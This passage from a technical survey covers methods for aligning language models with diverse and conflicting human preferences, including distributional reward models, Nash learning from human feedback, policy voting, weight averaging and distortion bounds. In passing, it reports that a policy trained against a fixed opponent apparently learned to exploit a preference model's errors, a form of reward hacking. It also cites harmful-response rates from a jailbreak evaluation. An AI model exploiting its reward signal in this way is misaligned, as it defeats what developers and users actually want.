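Distributional preference learning, the method behind the jailbreak results described earlier, needs no information about raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One gives each response a mean score μ and a spread s, and predicts

P(y over z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A wide spread pulls predictions towards 50%. The fit therefore gives a wide spread to a response that does about equally well against strong and weak rivals. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

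The method worked as intended in a synthetic test. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each response a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number. At 0.8 or above, its utility was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda scores, while the distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the responses at 0.8 or above.

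The method can still miss disagreement entirely. In the three-response example, every pair is tied, so equal means predict the data perfectly whatever the spread. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so it can't capture that the people who like one may be the people who dislike the other. It can flag a contested response, but it doesn't identify who is on each side.

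To train one policy, developers must reduce each spread to a single number. The jailbreak experiment used the bottom 1% of the range, and all the improvement came from this cautious choice. Without it, the two versions preferred the harmful response in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model (25.1%).

The share of variation that the responses explain is also hard to interpret on its own, because no fixed threshold signals a conflict. It was 0.53 both for the mixed data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other. Developers can use it to compare datasets under the same version.

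*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also needs no group labels. It models differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another by replacing the fixed β in the DPO loss with a random value drawn from a learned distribution. The method produces one policy and improved the average result across demographic subgroups in tests on PRISM with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. But β is always positive, so it changes the strength of a preference but not its direction. If two groups want opposite things, the model still treats their conflict as noise around a shared ranking.

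### Matching the share of raters on each side

Halpern and colleagues train a small set of weighted reward models without trying to identify the real groups. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response to the other should match the share of raters who do. They call such a set pairwise calibrated and measure its error by the average squared difference between that weight and that share. The data must include several raters' choices on each pair but need not record who made them.

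Many different sets of reward models can be calibrated to the same data. In the three-response example, two models ranking the responses A, B, C and C, B, A would match the data perfectly for every pair of responses, but so would two models ranking them B, A, C and C, A, B. Halpern and colleagues accept any calibrated set. They note that recovering how often each response is people's first choice would require richer questions, such as asking raters to pick the best of several responses.

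They prove that the number of models needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. But no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set of models in general, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every share, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Their practical method trains one model on the observed shares, then trains each new model on the remaining error and readjusts the weights, stopping when another model would add little.

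They tested sets of up to eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on three datasets with human raters and one with model-generated scores. On new prompts, sets of two to four models matched the shares better than any single model could if it always sided with the higher-scoring response. Gains levelled off at around six models. Such a single model is fairly easy to beat, because if 70% of raters prefer y, always picking y puts the share at 100%, a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 70% directly. The advantage of a set is that it contains several coherent rankings. The models ranked responses to new prompts differently, though they agreed more on the smallest dataset, a collection of Reddit summaries.

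A calibrated set could include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but their definition of an outlier is of little use when disagreement is widespread. An outlier must disagree with raters more than twice as often as the best possible model does. In one of their datasets, MultiPref, the average majority was 63%, so the best model disagrees with raters at least 37% of the time. The worst possible model reverses the best one's ranking, so it disagrees at most 63% of the time. That is less than twice 37%, so no model could count as an outlier.

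Developers then train a separate policy on each reward model. They can show users an answer from each policy, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random for each prompt according to the weights. From outside, random drawing looks like a single policy, similar to one trained to match population shares, but developers must keep all the models. The data fit more than one set of reward models, so they do not determine how such a system behaves. In the three-response example, if each policy gives its reward model's top response, the system produces B either never or half the time, depending on the set.

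### Correcting DPO with two labels from the same rater

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) train a single policy to maximize average reward across user types. They argue for an average because max-min and the Nash product depend on the zero point of each type's rewards, which preference comparisons do not determine.

Ordinary DPO does not maximise that average, as one of their examples shows. Three groups of equal size read summaries. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But if raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer medium summaries in 50.3%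 of comparisons with either long or short ones, so DPO ranks medium summaries first.

The error comes from the shape of σ. DPO takes the share of raters who prefer y to be σ of the average reward gap, whereas the actual share is the average of σ applied to each rater's gap. Because σ flattens out at the extremes, a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. Shirali and colleagues add a correction term:

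share ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where d is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across raters, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. For medium against long summaries, the average gap is −1/3. The uncorrected formula gives medium 41.7% of choices and the corrected one gives 48.9%, much closer to the true 50.3%.

V measures how much raters differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can recover it reliably from anonymous comparisons. Two labels from the same rater are enough to estimate it, even if they concern different prompts. A model trained on such pairs learns how one choice predicts another, and developers use it to estimate how often a random rater would choose the same response both times if asked the same question twice. In the summary example, a random rater would choose medium over long both times in about 36% of cases. The figure would be 25% if all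 raters shared the same near-even odds, and developers get the variance from the difference.

The correction does not guarantee the right ranking. Even with the exact variance and unlimited data, the corrected fit puts medium summaries slightly ahead. Larger differences can break the approximation. If the reward gap is −1 for 80% of users and 10 for the rest, as in the Pell Grant example, the formula gives a share of −0.16, which is impossible. Shirali and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number to keep training stable.

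In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the best policy favoured those on either side. The corrected version moved towards the best policy, and doubling the correction moved it further.

Their language-model experiment used another method, which needs a label from every type of user on every pair and trains only on pairs where all the types agree. This works because the odds that a unanimous verdict goes to one response over the other are the product of each type's odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps. In the summary example, the three groups agree on medium against long only about 9% of the time, but when they do, they choose long 2.7 times as often as medium, and long also has the higher average reward.

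Discarding disagreements can leave very little data. If ten types each split evenly and independently, they all agree on about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct loss of this general form must discard disagreements to find the best policy reliably. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who liked long, short or medium texts, the method's agreement with the average reward was 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for DPO. But the simulation avoided losing data by redrawing the three labels for each pair until they agreed, which developers cannot do with real raters. A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the comparisons with the average and run ordinary DPO.

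Response times might provide the missing information without identifying anyone, because raters tend to answer quickly when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of an anonymous pool. The proof relies on a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a choice. It also assumes that all raters share the same threshold, but in practice a cautious rater may answer slowly despite having a strong preference.

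### Building simulated raters

With simulated raters, developers know which persona made each choice, and they can ask every persona to judge every pair as often as they like. But the personas may not choose as real people would.

*PERSONA* (2024) introduced a testbed of personas modelled on the US population. The testbed starts from the American Community Survey's microdata files, which contain individual people's survey responses. These files show how traits such as age and income combine in one person, while standard census tables give totals for each trait and only limited information about combinations. The files do not cover personality or interests, and generating such details by fixed rules proved difficult. The pipeline therefore selects several categories for each persona to ensure variety and uses GPT-4 to write the final profile. A language model can then judge responses as that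 persona would.

Other personas represent specific people. *PRISM-X* (2026) had GPT-4o simulate participants in PRISM, using their demographics, self-described values and written instructions. In one version, the simulated user ranked four transcripts of the real participant's conversations with different models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The second version is closer to replacing the participant, because the simulated user must also decide what to ask.

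### How closely do personas match people?

A set of personas can misrepresent a population even if every profile is plausible. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compared several persona sets' answers on psychological questionnaires with human data, and found persistent mismatches in publicly available sets. Resampling the personas to match the human distribution cut the error by nearly half in tests with two models. Selecting personas at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from changing the mix. Such a change can improve the aggregate results without making any individual persona more accurate.

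Adding detail to a profile may not help much either. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, found that personas with no described traits made choices remarkably similar to those of personas with detailed demographics and personalities. The detailed personas did not systematically match people better. Their stated reasons differed from human reasons even when the choices agreed, and the gap between simulated and human preferences was wider for more complex material. These results may not fully apply to judgements of chatbot answers, but they are a reason not to treat a detailed profile as evidence of accuracy.

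This kind of error is especially harmful when the aim is to represent disagreement. Suppose a group always prefers z to y, but its personas follow the underlying model's preference for y half the time. Their labels split evenly, so the group appears indifferent. Max-min training would then not protect the group's preference for z. Collecting more labels from the same personas would only make the false result look more certain.

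*Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas. It found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative, so readers of many of them have little basis for judging representativeness.

### Where to spend a limited number of human labels

One remedy is the method of Ding and colleagues, described earlier, which uses a model to label most comparisons and collects human labels where the expected benefit is greatest. It has to estimate the model's errors before any human labels are available, so it compares the model's predictions with the average prediction of three other language models. If all four models share a misconception about a group, the method will miss the error and assign few human labels to that group.

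In tests on four collections of synthetic personas, obtaining true labels for a selected 20% of comparisons raised the average label-quality score from about 82% to 90%. For the worst-represented tenth of personas, the score rose from about 77% to 87%. When the same number of comparisons was chosen at random, the average rose to about 85%.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happens when developers give one group priority. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of personas directed more than a third of the budget to them. Label quality rose by nine to ten points for those personas, but fell somewhat on average and for the worst-represented personas. These priorities made much less difference after training. In two collections, four different settings changed each measure of the policy's predictive quality by at most 0.13 points, while choosing labels by expected benefit instead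 of at random improved it by at least 0.37. The shared model may also have learned about other groups from one group's better labels, which would explain why the initial advantage largely disappeared.

In a small human evaluation, 13 people ranked four policies' answers to 96 prompts. The policy trained with 20% true labels had an average rank of 2.30, almost the same as the one trained entirely on true labels and better than the 2.75 for random selection. The fully labelled policy still came first more often, in 38% of rankings compared with 27%. The evaluators judged whether each answer suited a written profile, so their rankings do not show whether a real person matching that profile would have liked it.

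## Can votes or policies be combined without a common reward scale?

A weighted average or a max-min policy needs the groups' rewards on a common scale, which comparisons do not provide. A voting rule needs only the raters' preferences between responses. Ordinary RLHF already behaves like one such rule, the Borda count, in which adding a losing response can change the winner. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy on head-to-head results, without rewards. Other methods combine whole policies by voting over them or by averaging the weights of trained networks.

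### When majorities run in a circle

In the earlier 60/40 example, response A was the Condorcet winner because a majority preferred it to each of the others. Some groups of raters have no Condorcet winner. Suppose 25% rank three responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 5% rank them A, C, B. Then A beats B with 60% of raters, B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 70%.

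Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives B and C equal rewards and puts A last, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. A policy that always gives the same response is also unsatisfactory, since at least 60% of raters would prefer some other response.

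### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the response that a random rater would prefer. The aim is to

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that the rater prefers π's response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Both players have the same options, so one policy can serve for both, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

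For the cycle above, the equilibrium gives A with probability 1/3, B with 4/9 and C with 2/9. The next table checks this by pitting the mixture against a rival that always gives one response:

| Rival's response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

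For A, the average is 1/3 × 50% + 4/9 × 60% + 2/9 × 30% = 50%. A rival that mixes responses gets an average of these results, so it cannot beat the policy either.

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. If B leads C by 30 points, C leads A by 40 and A leads B by 20, then A, B and C appear in the ratio 30:40:20. C has the largest single victory but the smallest probability. Because C beats A by so much, the policy has to produce B, which beats C, often enough to keep C from winning.

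Voting theorists already knew this rule as the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning produces one if raters with no preference choose at random. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the combined probability of the response and its copies, which is useful when a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

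The protection against irrelevant alternatives is limited. Removing a response that the lottery never picks changes nothing, but removing one that it sometimes picks can change the order of the rest. In the cycle, for example, the policy is more likely to give B than A, but without C it would always give A.

### Training one policy against itself

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how many raters prefer the first. Munos and colleagues built one by prompting a language model to pick the better of two summaries and then training it on human comparisons. With 3 billion parameters, it agreed with human choices about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. With unlimited data, the preference model's prediction for two responses does not depend on which other responses raters saw,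 whereas a fitted reward does.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that training needs only one policy. Two players that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule make the same changes at every step, so the second is redundant. In practice, the policy generates several responses, a preference model or a rater compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward.

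This reward is like a Borda score measured against the policy's current output, so it changes as the policy does. In the 60/40 example, where B is the Borda winner, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first moves towards B, because every rater prefers B to C. It also produces C less often. Once C's share falls below 20%, A wins more often against the policy's output than B does, and the policy moves towards A, the Condorcet winner.

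When preferences form a cycle, self-play may keep circling the equilibrium instead of settling on it. A policy that mostly produces A makes C more rewarding, which then makes B more rewarding, and then A again. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers the average of all policies produced during training. Storing that many large models would take a lot of space.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this by changing the opponent. At each step it blends the current policy π with the starting model π₀ by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. It then sets

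new π(y) ∝ blend(y) · exp(η · P(y beats blend)),

where η is the step size. The game includes the usual drift penalty, with price β. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of this penalised game, with a KL distance of at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T steps. A small β gives the policy more freedom but makes the bound much weaker. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can set each response's probability separately, which training a neural network does not allow.

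### What the experiments tested

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on three options, with three simulated populations whose majorities formed a cycle. Across different population sizes, the policy came very close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. In tests with simulated robots, self-play often learned from fewer comparisons than the reward-model method. But it did noticeably worse in some environments when they randomly flipped some preferences, because it had no learned model to average out the noise. They did not test language models.

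The experiments in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* used a language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the only task was to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. In the five-person colour example described earlier, RLHF almost always produced red, while self-play almost always produced blue, the majority's favourite. When green, the third colour, was removed, both methods produced blue. When the three colours formed an even cycle, self-play produced each about a third of the time, while RLHF always produced green. The theory therefore works in a real network when there are three one-word answers, but the experiments did not test it on open-ended responses.

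Munos and colleagues ran a more realistic test on summaries of Reddit posts, training every policy for 10,000 steps. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged the results, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

| Training method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, blend with 12.5% starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
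| Training only to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The Nash-MD policy in the third row beat all thirteen others in the full comparison, which makes it a Condorcet winner among them. The policy in the last row, which trained against a fixed opponent, beat that opponent but lost badly to the others, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors.

Munos and colleagues say they were not trying to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. The two methods used different learned models and different drift penalties, and the test did not measure how well either handled disagreement between groups of raters.

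Others have since developed the approach. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the blend as a compromise between pure self-play and staying close to the original data. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) seeks the same equilibrium for language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does so for image generators, adding a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the last.

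### Why a 51% majority gets every answer

Nash learning randomises when majorities form a cycle, but this does not make it proportional. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A. A policy that always gives A wins 51% of comparisons against one that always gives B, so the unregularised equilibrium is to give A every time. If the same 51% agree on every prompt, the other 49% never get the answer they want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a near-tie to show that RLHF and Nash learning share this problem. It also points out that a tiny shift in opinion can switch the policy from always giving A to always giving B.

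The drift penalty makes the outcome less extreme, but not proportional to the vote. The equilibrium then has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, but with each response's win rate in place of its reward. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.008, the value used in the summary experiment, the policy gives A 78% of the time for a 51/49 split and more than 99.99% of the time for a 60/40 split.

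Even in a cycle, the probabilities do not match the sizes of the groups. In the example above, 30% of raters rank C first, but the policy gives C only 22% of the time. Suppose the 5% who rank A, C, B switch to C, A, B. C's lead over A grows from 40 to 50 points, and the new equilibrium gives A 30%, B 50% and C 20%, so C becomes less likely after gaining supporters. Voting theorists call this non-monotonicity, and Kim and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

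They also prove that maximal lotteries fail even a weak requirement that each response's probability reflect the share of raters who rank it first, and that a group's size does not limit how much it can gain by misreporting. Random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and follows that person's preference, would match first-choice shares exactly. But pooled comparisons do not determine those shares, as the earlier example of two populations with every pair tied showed. Nash learning does not help in that example, because every policy is an equilibrium of the unregularised game.

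A method that avoids comparing rewards also can't take account of how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, the equilibrium always leaves the information out, as RLHF does. Even so, Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that Nash learning has an optimal worst-case guarantee on social welfare.

### Voting over policies

Developers who have a separate reward function for each person can hold a vote over whole policies, but there are infinitely many policies, so nobody can list them in order. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) instead represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes the set of all policies a geometric shape. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies the person likes no more than that one. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant to them leaves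 the rank unchanged.

Various voting rules then apply to policies. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank. Quantile fairness picks the policy whose lowest rank from any person is highest. The proportional veto core lets x% of people veto x% of the policies, so 60% of people cannot all prefer more than 40% of the policies to the chosen one.

With one prompt and two responses, a policy is just the probability of giving A. The rules treat the 51/49 split very differently:

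| Rule | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, no drift penalty | 100% |
| Borda count over policies | 100% |
| Proportional veto core | 51% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% |

The veto core is proportional here because the 51% group can reject any policy that produces A less than 51% of the time, and the 49% group can reject any policy that produces it more often. Quantile fairness does not depend on the groups' sizes.

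Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies for every person, however many people there are. They also prove that no higher figure is possible in general. Suppose three people each dislike a different one of three responses and value the other two equally. An even mixture ranks above 4/9 of all policies for each of them, and any other mixture ranks lower for someone. (The proof in the paper instead gives each person one favourite response, for which the even mixture actually reaches 5/9, but the bound itself is correct.)

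Measuring by volume makes the result depend on how developers count responses, which is a drawback for language models. Suppose A comes in two wordings that everyone considers equally good. Because there are now more ways to produce A, the same veto rule gives A in one wording or the other 71% of the time instead of 51%. A language model can produce an enormous number of such near-copies, so developers would have to decide which responses count as the same.

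Some of these rules are also hard to compute. Developers can compute the veto core and quantile fairness efficiently if they can estimate volumes, but finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is hard even to approximate. Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse and stated their rewards on very different scales. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal outcomes, summing rewards scored 0.44 and almost ignored one person, max-min scored 0.29, and Borda and quantile fairness both scored about 0.02.

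These results show how much damage mismatched scales can do, but they probably overstate the advantage of voting. The comparison rescaled each person's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring outcomes, but it did not include the simpler remedy of rescaling the rewards the same way before adding them up.

### Averaging the weights of trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combine the networks themselves. They start from one pretrained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts:

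θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … , where the λs are at least zero and add up to one.

Developers can change the λs after training to get a different trade-off. With two rewards, this takes only two training runs, whereas training on mixtures of the rewards takes a new run for every trade-off.

Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless model, so the method relies on the copies staying close to their shared starting point. It also relies on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models include the best available trade-offs, meaning those where no model from the same training procedure could do better on one reward without doing worse on another. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting and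 otherwise rely on experiments.

In the earlier 95/5 example, one copy would learn to give A and the other B. If the first hypothesis holds, averaging them with λ at two thirds for the first copy would give each group at least 0.733, the same as the max-min policy. Developers could get exactly 0.733 without relying on any hypothesis by picking one of the two models at random for each prompt, with the same weights. Averaging leaves only one model to keep and may do better, but it can also do worse if the hypothesis fails.

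Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7b, with one reward model that favoured complete summaries and another that favoured factual ones. The averaged models performed about as well as models trained on mixtures of the rewards. On a measure of distance from ideal performance, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 for news and 1.176 for Reddit posts, while the models trained on mixtures scored 0.340 and 1.186. But a summary can be both complete and factual, so these two rewards conflicted much less than the preferences of two groups that want opposite answers.

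The method also does not specify how to choose the λs. If the model is for one user, developers can try several settings and keep the one that user likes best. With several groups, however, the λs determine how much influence each group has, and choosing them to maximise the groups' average reward would again require a common scale.

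## What goes wrong even when every rater is honest?

In the Pell Grant example, RLHF lowered social welfare even though every rater was honest, because comparisons don't record how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large such losses can become. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population of raters. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

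### How much welfare comparisons can hide

Gölz and colleagues assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater picks x over y with probability

σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))).

The number s describes how reliably raters pick the response they value more, and it is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which elsewhere stands for the drift price.) If raters pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

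Suppose s has that value. A minority of 18.7% values response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81.3% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time, while the majority's preference is so mild that its members still choose A 38.7% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and all the other pairs are tied too. A's average utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, so A is 2.3 times as good. But because the data contain only ties, a method has to guess, and if there are many responses, it will almost always miss A.

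The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split, because σ flattens out. Making the majority's preference even milder gives a limit that no method can beat if each rater supplies one comparison:

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.34 when s is 4.6 and 5.0 when s is 10. More reliable raters make the problem worse because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes indicate how strong their preferences are. In the older theory of distortion, where voters never make mistakes, there is no limit to the share of the available welfare that the Borda count can lose.

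A method that links several choices by the same rater might avoid the limit. But the limit still applies to any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of probability if that response loses a majority vote against every other response. RLHF and Nash learning both do this.

Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. The proof bounds the curve σ from above with a straight line. When s is 4.6, the chance that a rater picks x over y is at most 0.5 + 1.149 · u(x) − 0.49 · u(y). Averaging over raters turns the two utilities into social welfare. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, including the policy with the highest welfare, so 1.149 times the Nash policy's welfare must be at least 0.49 times the highest welfare. The highest welfare is therefore at most 2.34 times the Nash policy's.

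RLHF without a drift penalty picks the Borda winner, which may lose to the best response head to head. The proof for RLHF has to apply the ceiling twice, so the guarantee is squared, to about 5.5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's true worst case is always worse than Nash learning's when there are three or more responses, and at least about twice as bad when s is large. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

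### When the comparison data do not match the model

RLHF can do much worse if its policy must also stay close to the starting model. The fair benchmark is then the best policy within the same KL distance. Suppose s is 4.6 again and the raters have these utilities:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (96%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (4%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

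C is clearly best, but suppose the starting model almost never produces it. Training can then only move probability between A and B. A is 4.8 times as good as B, and raters choose it over B 69% of the time.

Now suppose C appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which B wins 4.9% of the time and A only 4.4%. The Bradley–Terry fit gives B the higher reward, so RLHF trains the policy to produce B. Nash learning compares the policy only with alternatives it could actually adopt, so it compares A with B directly and chooses A.

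The ratio in such examples grows exponentially with s. When s is 10, A can be more than 600 times as good as B for a similar population. Gölz and colleagues also show that no bound based on s alone holds for RLHF's distortion if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. They cite Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices, as an example because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

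Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the second covers a case that the first left open, in which the comparison data come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s · B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. In the example above, B is enormous because of C. If the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate.

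The two papers' results are compatible:

| Assumptions | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No drift limit, responses drawn independently | between order s and order s² | about s/2 |
| Drift limit, any comparison data | can grow exponentially with s | about s/2 |
| Drift limit, dependent pairs | no limit | about s/2 |
| Drift limit, matching data, clipped rewards | order s | about s/2 |

Developers should be close to the last row if they ask raters to compare the starting model's own responses, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That is a good reason not to treat the exponential result as a forecast for ordinary RLHF. But even where the growth rates match, RLHF could still be worse than Nash learning by a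 constant factor.

### Guarantees for separate groups

Low distortion for the whole population can still leave a group badly off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that one trained policy can meet the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The policy must know which groups each user belongs to, in training and in use, and it may answer different users differently.

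Suppose half of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other half value A at 0 and B at 1. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of ½. A policy that adapts to each user's type can achieve 1. Its distortion is then ½, because the benchmark is still the best policy that treats everyone alike.

If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning on each one separately. But a user might belong to "over 60", "coffee expert" and "works from home", and can receive only one mixture of responses. Treating each combination as its own group could require solving 2^K separate problems for K groups, most with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mixture of responses and one weight for each original group. A user receives a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. Each comparison updates every group that contains the rater, and the final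 policy averages the blends from all training rounds. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

If group membership doesn't predict what people want, the worst-case limit is no better than before. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the drift limit allows the policy to produce it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

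Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Every method had to stay fairly close to an even mix of the coffees. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with the even mix without any training, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but lowered that of several groups.

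The simulated raters in that test never made mistakes, and the theory gives no guarantee for that case. With s set to 4, the figures were similar, at 1.09 and 1.27. The experiments involved choosing among a few fixed options, not training a language model, so they are stronger evidence for the method of combining preferences than for its use at scale.

### How paraphrases change the scores

Developers can merge exact copies of a response, but paraphrases are harder to find, and Borda-like rules are sensitive to them. Take the earlier example in which 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Now add three paraphrases of A and suppose that raters split evenly between the four wordings:

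| | One wording of A | Four wordings of A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of B | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Reward of C | −1.24 | −0.77 |
| How often the policy gives A in any wording | 4% | 66% |
| How often the policy gives B | 96% | 34% |

The last two rows assume a drift penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that gives A, B and C equal probability, with A's third divided among its wordings. Although no rater has changed their mind, paraphrasing A improves its relative position because each wording now has three near-even contests against A's other wordings, while B has three more contests that it loses 60 to 40.

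Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a condition for avoiding this. Given a measure of distance between responses, a method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. This is stricter than requiring the same winner, which matters because the policy depends on the gaps between rewards. They prove that standard reward learning does not meet this condition.

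Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. A response's weight w is the chance that a random point in the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The training loss multiplies each comparison between y and z by w(y) · w(z) and adds a small penalty on large rewards. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the four wordings of A each get a weight of about one twelfth. Together they have the same influence as the original A, which restores B's lead of about 0.31.

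The guarantee requires raters' choices to change gradually with distance, which could fail if the distance measure treats two answers as close because they differ only by the word "not". Halpern and colleagues observe that with the remedy, developers don't need to find every duplicate but do need to decide which responses count as close. Robustness is also not always desirable. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* notes that if the dataset is unrepresentative, extra responses may contain useful information that should change the rewards.

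Nash learning handles exact copies well but can still react to near-copies. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and a paraphrase of A does just as well against every other response. If 51% of raters slightly prefer the paraphrase to A, the unregularised policy switches to it entirely. Here the switch is harmless because both wordings give the same answer.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

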